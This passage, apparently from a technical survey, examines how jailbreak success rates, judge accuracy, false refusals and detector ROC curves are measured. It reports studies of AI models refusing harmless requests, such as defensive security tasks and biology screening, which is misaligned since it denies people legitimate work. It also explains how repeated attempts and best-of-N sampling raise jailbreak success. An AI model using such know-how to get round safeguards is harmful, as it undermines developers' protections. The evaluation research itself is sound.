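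1 − C·N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and further attempts help slowly.

In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average chance of success per attempt is about 9%. Under the Beta model, 100 attempts per request break about 74% of requests, whereas they would break practically all of them if every request had the same 9% chance. To extrapolate from n attempts to N, Feng and colleagues multiply the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 26% by about 0.4, so the success rate rises to nearly 90%. They report that this method, using 100 attempts per request, predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared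 with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Their results also show that the ranking of attacks can change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another at first but a higher one by the 15th attempt. Detectors could change rank in the same way, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for a persistent attacker.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. For a request that works half the time, five attempts give a success rate of 3% under this rule and 97% under the usual one, which requires only one success. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the usual rule is the relevant one for a developer worried about a single dangerous answer.

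### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests it covers, and the attacker's conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they developed the attack on the model under test.

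A comparison has to meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The group gives the analogy of a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that no sample size could fix. Measurement validity means that the measured rates are good estimates of those probabilities. A comparison fails this requirement if its list of harmful requests contains harmless ones or its judge makes too many mistakes.

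Their main example is a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack on Llama-2 13B and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, while the older attack collected only one answer. If each try had a 1% chance of working, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the two percentages could differ this much even if the methods were equally good.

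Chouldechova's group then reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama-2. The original paper had credited its attack's success to changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. In the rerun, the success rate for single answers stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose as randomness increased. More randomness gave many requests that would otherwise fail a small chance of success, and over 49 tries those small chances produced successes.

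They also sent each of the 160 requests to Llama-2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges. Many of the requests were not really harmful, so 83% overstates how often the model gave dangerous help. But both studies used the same requests, and most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

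The same argument applies to detectors. If one paper reports a 70% reduction in attack success and another reports 50%, the first detector is not necessarily better. The second paper's test may have allowed more attempts, used attacks developed on the guarded model, or set a stricter limit on false positives. The paired design avoids these problems within one experiment but not between experiments. The group does not object to red-teaming that aims only to find a working attack, since a single example proves that a weakness exists.

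### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

People can grade a few hundred answers carefully, but tests often produce many thousands, so researchers usually use an automated judge. The simplest kind searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It fails when a model refuses in unexpected words, apologises and then complies, or rambles without refusing or helping.

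*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the results of Garak, a popular open-source program that attacks a model and reports success rates. Rules such as keyword searches make up 82% of Garak's judges. The group ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's judges graded the answers, and so did Grok-4.1, using a general instruction. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

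To see which method was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In those 22 categories, Garak's judges matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 is an imperfect reference. It matched the first author's labels on 93% of 200 answers, and it may share some blind spots with other language models such as Grok-4.1.

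A second kind of judge is a classifier trained for the task. The best known is HarmBench's, a version of Llama-2 13B that is given the original request and the answer and classifies whether the answer carries out the request. A third kind is an ordinary chat model with grading instructions. It is easy to set up, but its results depend on the model and the wording of the instructions.

Rubrics break the decision into parts. The StrongREJECT rubric gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. Another rubric, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. If three sub-questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an answer scores 1, 0 and 0.5 on them, its total is 0.6. With two grades, JADES counts any total above 0.25 as a success, so this answer would raise the attack success rate as much as a complete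 one. With three grades, JADES counts a total between 0.25 and 0.75 as a partial success.

### Checking the judges against people

Three audits from 2026 compared automated judges with human labels. The simplest, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), used 596 answers from the data that HarmBench's developers had set aside to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. Precision is the share of answers flagged as harmful by a judge that are harmful. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported.

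| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The answers are the same in every row, yet the rate ranges from 3% to 53%. The prompted judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger model would probably miss less. The classifier also had an advantage because it was tested on its own developers' data. Gao found that every judge could be fooled by changes that left the harmful content in place, which is a reason to read some of the answers by hand even when a judge has been accurate in earlier tests.

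In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the methods need a chat model, and Mu used the same 27-billion-parameter model for all five so that differences between them would come from the methods. On the first set, 400 answers from four models, JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers, StrongREJECT's rubric on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES wrongly labelled 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful.

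The second set has 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. JADES came first again, agreeing with the human labels 95.2% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge, a chat model that gives a single overall verdict, agreed 85.5% of the time, but only 65% of the answers it labelled successful really were. A judge that labelled every answer a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu points out that each set came from the creators of one of the six methods, whose idea of a successful jailbreak may have shaped both the set and the method. JADES's creators supplied the first set, so its result on the second is better evidence of its accuracy.

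*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the most pessimistic audit. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both unaltered and with four kinds of attack. Of the answers that a StrongREJECT classifier marked as harmful, people rated 6,642 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370, and outside workers who had passed a quiz rated the rest. The researchers checked 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

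The group tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half were harmful and random guessing would be 50% accurate. Many judges did little better than chance. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, another judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

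The same HarmBench classifier had agreed with people on about 90% of answers in the other two audits. Screening explains part of the difference, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already classified as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals and kept that judge's mistakes, which other judges tend to share. Leaving out refusals can't explain all of the difference, because Mu's second set has none either and the judges did much better on it. The models and attacks were also different. The result is good evidence that judges often misgrade answers that look harmful at first sight, but it does not mean that they do no better than chance on a typical set of answers.

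Having several judges vote did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Schwinn's group also identified 41 requests whose answers are easier to judge, and average accuracy rose to 70% on those requests. Using only those requests would make a test more reliable but leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

Judge errors inflate the measured success rate much more when an attacker can make repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, an attacker who collects 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. One attack in this audit, which used up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate on one model but the lowest after the group corrected for wrongly counted answers.

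Researchers can also agree on what an answer says and still grade it differently. Schwinn and colleagues counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Tehabsim and colleagues asked whether anyone could act on the answer. They checked 40 attacks that the HarmBench classifier had counted as successful, and only three passed. That is 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%, so even at the top of the range, most of the attacks the classifier counted as successful would have given the attacker nothing usable.

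### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people have graded some of the answers, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the reported rate. Let a be the true attack success rate. The expected reported rate is

sensitivity × a + false-positive rate × (1 − a),

where the false-positive rate is now the judge's, meaning the share of harmless answers that it calls harmful. Take a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The judge reports 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%. In 1,000 answers, it correctly finds 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly adds 49 harmless ones.

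Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate. This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a version of it with confidence intervals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing. If the judge is only slightly better than that, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the numerator cause large errors in the estimate, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes.

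Even a good judge's errors are hard to correct for when successful attacks are rare. Suppose researchers test the judge on 200 harmless answers and it gets ten wrong, for an estimated false-positive rate of 5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, which puts the corrected attack success rate between zero and about 5%. The researchers would need to label far more answers to distinguish a 2% success rate from zero.

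Gao and Schwinn's group use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. In Gao's data, this lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% from human labels. The correction doesn't help when a judge misses most harmful answers. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, which a detector changes, so precision measured on the undefended model will be wrong for the defended one.

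Judge errors can make a detector look better than it is, even in a paired test. If the detector in the 2% example flags 70% of the attacks that work and 95% of those that fail, as in the first table, true attack success falls from 2% to 0.6%, a 70% reduction. But the detector also removes most of the harmless answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes, so the reported rate falls from 6.7% to about 0.8%, an apparent reduction of 88%.

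The judge may also make different kinds of errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge tends to miss harmful answers from the first system and to mark safe answers from the second as harmful, the measured rates can be 46% for the first and 60% for the second. They cite a study whose judges often mistook safe responses by Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so for other models. The human-labelled sample therefore needs answers from each model and each kind of attack in the test.

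### Answers that are no use to the attacker

A model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. It may lack the relevant knowledge, invent details, or give instructions too vague to follow. The jailbreak itself can also make the answer less useful, because the model has to interpret the disguise as well as answer the question.

Researchers can measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy by applying it to difficult but harmless questions with known answers. Cunningham and colleagues did so with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, and 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. The group found the difference between the two worrying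 because it suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy even less.

Later results from Anthropic support that concern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. On four of the five sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak.

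Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training fell by 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate the loss on the long projects that worry developers most. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks causing a large loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

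Grading the content of each answer accounts for some of this loss. In their human red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each dangerous question, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. This separates useful answers from empty ones, but the standard rises as models improve. An answer that counts as a success against a weak model could therefore count as a failure against a stronger one, even though it would help an attacker just as much.

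## How are false refusals measured?

A false refusal happens when a system refuses a harmless request. Three easily confused numbers describe how often a system with a detector does this. The detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. The system's false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that either the model or the detector refuses. The added refusals are the system's false-refusal rate minus the rate for the same model without the detector.

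Suppose researchers send 10,000 harmless requests to a model that refuses 3.0% of them on its own, and then install a detector that blocks everything it flags.

| Harmless requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model alone refuses | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| The model alone answers | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The model would have refused 60 of those requests anyway, so the detector adds 40 refusals, or 0.4 percentage points. In total, the system refuses 340 requests, a false-refusal rate of 3.4%.

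A developer deciding whether to install the detector mainly needs the 0.4-point increase in refusals, because the 3.4% total includes requests the model refuses without the detector. The detector's own 1.0% flag rate also matters, because its overlap with the model's refusals depends on the model. If the developer later retrained the model to answer all 10,000 requests and the detector still flagged the same 100, the detector would add 1.0 percentage point.

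Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier safeguard that read text instead of activations. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

### Separating the detector's refusals from the model's

A detector that blocks a prompt usually sends a fixed message in place of the model's answer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a request therefore can't count as both a block and a refusal by the model. Researchers can find the blocks in stored results by searching for the exact message, then use a judge to find the model's own refusals among the remaining responses.

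In the example above, this method would count 100 blocks and 240 refusals by the model. It would not show that the model would have refused 60 of the blocked requests anyway, because the model never responded to them. To measure how many refusals the detector adds, researchers also need to run the same requests without it.

Outsiders who test a commercial model often cannot run the same prompts with and without its classifier. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, a classifier run by Anthropic stopped 17.4% before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. About three-quarters of the refusals came from the classifier, but it may have added between zero and 17.4 percentage points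 to the refusal rate, depending on how many of the stopped prompts Opus 5 would have refused anyway.

### What counts as a refusal

Counting a model's refusals takes judgement, unlike counting a detector's flags. Searching for refusal phrases is as unreliable here as it is for grading attacks. Over all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, this kind of search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models gave it 20.9%. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge models gave 11.5%.

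Partial answers cause more disagreement. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells human graders to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) gives the scoring formulas for two common benchmarks. FalseReject counts a safe partial answer as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal as an error.

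The XSTest formula also includes harmful prompts, giving a weight of 250/450 to refusals of harmless prompts and 200/450 to full answers to harmful ones. A model that refuses 5% of the harmless prompts and answers 10% of the harmful ones gets an error rate of about 7.2%, more than half of which comes from answering harmful prompts rather than from false refusals.

The measured refusal rate depends on which answers count as refusals. In *RefusalBench*, a biology benchmark by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), three judge models sorted answers into five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. Across all models and prompts, 30.2% of the answers were direct or indirect refusals. Adding unusable responses brings this to 31.5%, and adding partial answers brings it to 47.3%.

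When a model refuses a harmless prompt, the user can also sometimes get an answer by sending it again, which doesn't work against a detector that reads only the prompt. Jordan sent each refused harmless prompt to the same model four more times. The models refused most of the prompts consistently, but between 2% and 15%, depending on the model, were each answered and refused at least once. Under looser rules for handling disagreements between the judges, the share rose to between 22% and 35%.

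### From ordinary instructions to disguised ones

Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, is a relatively easy source of harmless test prompts. A detector that flags many of them has a serious problem, but a low false refusal rate on Dolly is weak evidence about real users, whose prompts can look quite different. Some detectors were also built using Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues removed the Dolly prompts in MTK's reference bank from their tests, but MTK and the linear probe had still learned what harmless text looks like partly from other prompts in the collection.

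XSTest tests whether a system reacts to alarming words. Its 250 handwritten prompts, in ten categories, are harmless but sound dangerous, like the question about a bomb-shaped cake. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts, also in ten categories. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

Researchers often use only part of these sets, so two results on the same benchmark can come from different prompts. Jordan used 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench's difficult subset and all 250 harmless XSTest prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 from XSTest, and averages the two rates.

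A jailbreak detector might flag a harmless prompt because it contains alarming words, or because it uses an elaborate role-play or another feature of disguised attacks. XSTest's short questions don't test for the second kind of error. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests in adversarial form, but its test set has only 210 of them. In *CT0* (2026), a language-model judge wrongly flagged 30 of the 210, or 14.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%.

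Activation-based detectors especially need to be tested on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that simple classifiers in its probe experiments were accurate on ordinary and malicious prompts but not on these. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 per class did not change this. These prompts seem to produce activations similar to those of harmful prompts, so a test without them can make a probe look much better than it is.

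### Results on current models

Newer collections are harder than XSTest. The table shows how often the six models in Jordan's test refused prompts labelled harmless in each collection, plus one group labelled controversial in PHTest. A response counted as a refusal only if both judges agreed. The last column shows the share of prompts that Anthropic's classifier stopped. The Opus 5 column leaves these out.

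| Test set | Prompts | Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Blocked for Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| PHTest, harmless | 2,027 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| PHTest, controversial | 1,149 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 10.2% | 20.1% | 12.4% |
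| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench, difficult | 1,319 | 6.2% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% | 15.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 45.2% | 13.0% |

XSTest no longer separates these models well, since a rate of 0.4% is one refusal in 250 safe prompts and 2.8% is seven. On FalseReject, released in 2025, every model refused at least 15% of the prompts. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because a prompt's label is only its creators' opinion, but the models rank in a fairly similar order across the harder sets.

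For Opus 5, the last column is often higher than the model's own refusal rate. On EVOREFUSE, testing only the model's written answers would give a rate of 2.2%, but users of the whole system would be refused on 12.3% of the prompts.

### Why difficult prompts don't give the rate for ordinary users

XSTest and similar sets use prompts chosen because they were likely to cause mistakes, so a false-refusal rate on them is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested two text classifiers on difficult OR-Bench prompts and on a set that they treat as ordinary harmless traffic. Their results imply that one classifier blocked 78 of 100 difficult prompts and 13 of 100 ordinary ones, while the other blocked 10 of 100 difficult prompts and 1 of 100 ordinary ones.

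Kramár's group at Google made the same comparison for activation probes. Their ordinary short prompts were coding requests, including real traffic with personal information removed. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the difficult ones, which included questions about famous security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. The probe the group selected for further work flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the difficult ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Which one raises fewer false alarms therefore depends on the share of security questions in a service's traffic.

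Harmless prompts can set off a detector for reasons unrelated to alarming words, so its false-positive rate on difficult prompts may not be an upper limit. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of XSTest, and argued that the false-positive rate in real use "would be negligible" because everyday requests are less ambiguous. That is plausible for short questions, but one probe tested by Kramár and colleagues flagged 6% of the experts' difficult prompts and 82% of harmless coding requests that the group had padded with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

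A developer also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár's group chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on borderline harmless prompts. They reasoned that most traffic is ordinary and that occasionally flagging a borderline prompt is acceptable. With these weights, a threshold that avoids flagging one ordinary prompt in 100 is worth choosing even if it flags up to 25 more borderline prompts in 100. This suits a general chat service, but the borderline prompts come mostly from people who work in security.

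### Who receives the refusals

A low overall false-positive rate can hide frequent refusals of one profession's requests. Suppose biologists send 0.2% of a service's harmless requests, and the detector blocks 20% of those and 0.02% of other harmless requests. The overall false-positive rate is only about 0.06%, but biologists receive two-thirds of the false alarms. Similarly, Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than text classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat.

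Test sets for a single field can expose this problem. Weidener's group, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, built 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task but name different targets, in this order: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the third, the wording of the task is unlikely to be the reason. Across 19 models in May 2026, overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

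Weidener and colleagues argue that the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model distinguishes between requests. They instead use Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. The measure counts every refusal of the riskiest prompts as correct, but those prompts describe legitimate research, so some of these refusals may also be mistakes.

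In an example from defensive work, *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 for harmless proteins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The reported error rates cover only the sequences that the models agreed to screen, so a model could have a low false-positive rate despite refusing many harmless sequences.

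Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These figures count vague answers as refusals and come from matching patterns in the text, so they are less reliable than rates from careful human grading.

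Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But on these figures only about 5% of requests contained such words, so most refusals must have had another cause. Models also refused more often when the request said the student had permission, 21.8% against 11.6%. When Campbell's group rewrote refused requests to remove those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse more often when a request claims authorisation, because attackers make such claims too.

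Whether a borderline request belongs in a harmless test set depends partly on who would send it, which test designers have to judge. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests separately on their offensive risk, their benefit to defenders, their technical complexity and how often legitimate users would make them. Test designers could use ratings like these to explain their labels, so that readers who would label requests differently could recalculate the result.

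### Attacks hidden in real logs

Logs of real users' prompts avoid the artificial selection of XSTest and the tidiness of Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues tested each detector on 500 harmless prompts from each of two public collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. Kramár's group used Google's own traffic, training probes on prompts from one product and testing them on prompts from another. Public logs may not resemble the traffic of a particular service, since a coding assistant and a general chatbot receive different requests.

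Real logs also contain attacks, and an automatic labelling system will mark some of them harmless. When the detector correctly flags one, the test counts a false positive. If c is the share of the "harmless" set that consists of attacks, f the true false-positive rate and d the detection rate on those attacks, the measured rate is

(1 − c)·f + c·d.

Suppose a detector flags 0.2% of harmless prompts and 80% of attacks. If one in 200 prompts in a supposedly harmless test set is actually an attack, the measured false refusal rate is 0.6%, three times the true rate. If the developer also uses this data to set the detector's threshold, high scores on the hidden attacks can push the threshold up and cause the detector to miss more attacks.

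Tehabsim and colleagues checked for this in WildChat, whose harmless labels are automatic, by removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak. The false-positive rates hardly changed, so obvious attacks were not the main reason that detectors flagged too much, though better disguised attacks could still have remained. Filtering the log with another safety classifier would remove more of them, but also the harmless prompts that look most suspicious, which a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. A better check is to have people read every flagged prompt without seeing its score. This is feasible because a detector with a false-positive rate near 1% flags only about five in 500 harmless prompts.

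### Messages, conversations and users

A false-refusal rate can be measured per message, per conversation or per person. The 0.38-point figure for Anthropic's earlier classifiers is per conversation, while Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system refuses 0.05% of queries in live traffic. Part of the difference may come from the unit, because a conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal.

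If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of messages independently, about 0.5% of ten-message conversations will contain a false alarm. Among 1,000 users who each send 200 messages a month, there will be about 100 false alarms, and about 95 users (9.5%) will get at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects and therefore certain people. If all 100 fell on five biologists, only 0.5% of users would be affected, but those five would average 20 refusals each that month. A report should therefore give the rate per user and show how the refusals are distributed, as well as the rate per message.

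### How many harmless prompts a test needs

If a detector flags 5 of 500 harmless prompts, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. A detector with a true rate of 1% would usually flag between one and ten prompts in a test of this size. Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for 1% and measured rates between 0.4% and 2.0% across twenty combinations of detector and model, so chance alone could explain the whole spread.

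Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. The same group calculated that a threshold set to flag 5% of 200 prompts could, by chance alone, have a true flag rate of about 9% on new prompts of the same kind. Differences between harmless datasets can move the rate further from 5%.

Showing that a rate is very low takes many more prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, this falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so 3,000 harmless prompts with no flags would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Showing the same thing would take about 4,700 prompts if one were flagged and about 6,300 if two were. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, would still fail the 3,000-prompt test most of the time, because it has only a 22% chance of producing no flags. Even with no flags, XSTest's 250 harmless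 prompts can only show that the rate is below about 1.2%.

The usual formula for a margin of error wrongly gives zero when there are no flags. Weidener and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which still work for rates near 0% and 100%. Their benchmark has 47 harmless prompts and collects five answers to each. If a model answered all 235 times, the upper limit on its false refusal rate would be 1.6% if the answers were independent, but 7.6% if the five answers to a prompt were always the same. The right limit for new prompts lies between these, and writing more prompts would narrow the interval faster than collecting more answers to each.

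Matched runs make small increases in refusals much easier to measure. In the example at the start, the detector added 40 refusals to 10,000 requests, or 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.5. If the researchers had compared two separate samples of 10,000, one with the detector and one without, the interval would have been about −0.1 to 0.9, and they couldn't have told whether the detector added any refusals.

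Even a large random sample contains too few requests from a small profession to measure its false-refusal rate well. In the service where biology makes up 0.2% of requests, a sample of 3,000 would contain about six from biologists, and the detector would flag one or two. Measuring the rate for biologists requires a separate collection of biology requests. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least about 300 of these requests with no refusals.

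## Why can a detector that ranks prompts well still miss most attacks?

A detector ranks prompts well when attacks usually score higher than harmless prompts. But it catches an attack only if the attack scores above a threshold, which developers set higher than the scores of nearly all harmless prompts so that few users get a false alarm. If only 5% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, an attack can outscore 94% of harmless prompts and still be missed. When every attack in a family scores at that level, the detector misses the whole family even though it ranks those attacks very well.

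### The ROC curve and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Suppose five harmless prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and four attacks score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Flagging scores above 0.8 catches one of the four attacks and no harmless prompts. Flagging scores above 0.45 catches all four attacks but also one of the five harmless prompts. On the curve, the detection rate therefore stays at 25% until the false-positive rate reaches 20%, where it rises to 100%.

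AUROC is the area under this curve, which in this example is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counting half. The attack scores higher in 17 of the example's 20 pairs, which again gives 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) weights all false-positive rates equally. Rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector can miss every attack at those rates and still have an AUROC as high as 0.99.

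We can also work out how much detection an AUROC guarantees. Let A be the AUROC and t the detection rate at a false-positive rate of α. To the left of α the curve is never higher than t, and to the right it is never higher than 1, so A is at most αt + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α.

An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that a detector catches any attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At a rate of 1%, the AUROC must exceed 0.99 to guarantee that it catches any. Detectors usually do better than this minimum. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, 50% at 1% and 17% at 0.05%. Real scores may be distributed differently.

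### Rare attacks and false alarms

The far left of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is low, matters most in practice because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks, and a detector that catches 80% of them produces 80 true flags. The false-positive rate determines how many of the other 999,900 requests are also flagged.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are attacks |
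|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 80 | about 80 | 50% |

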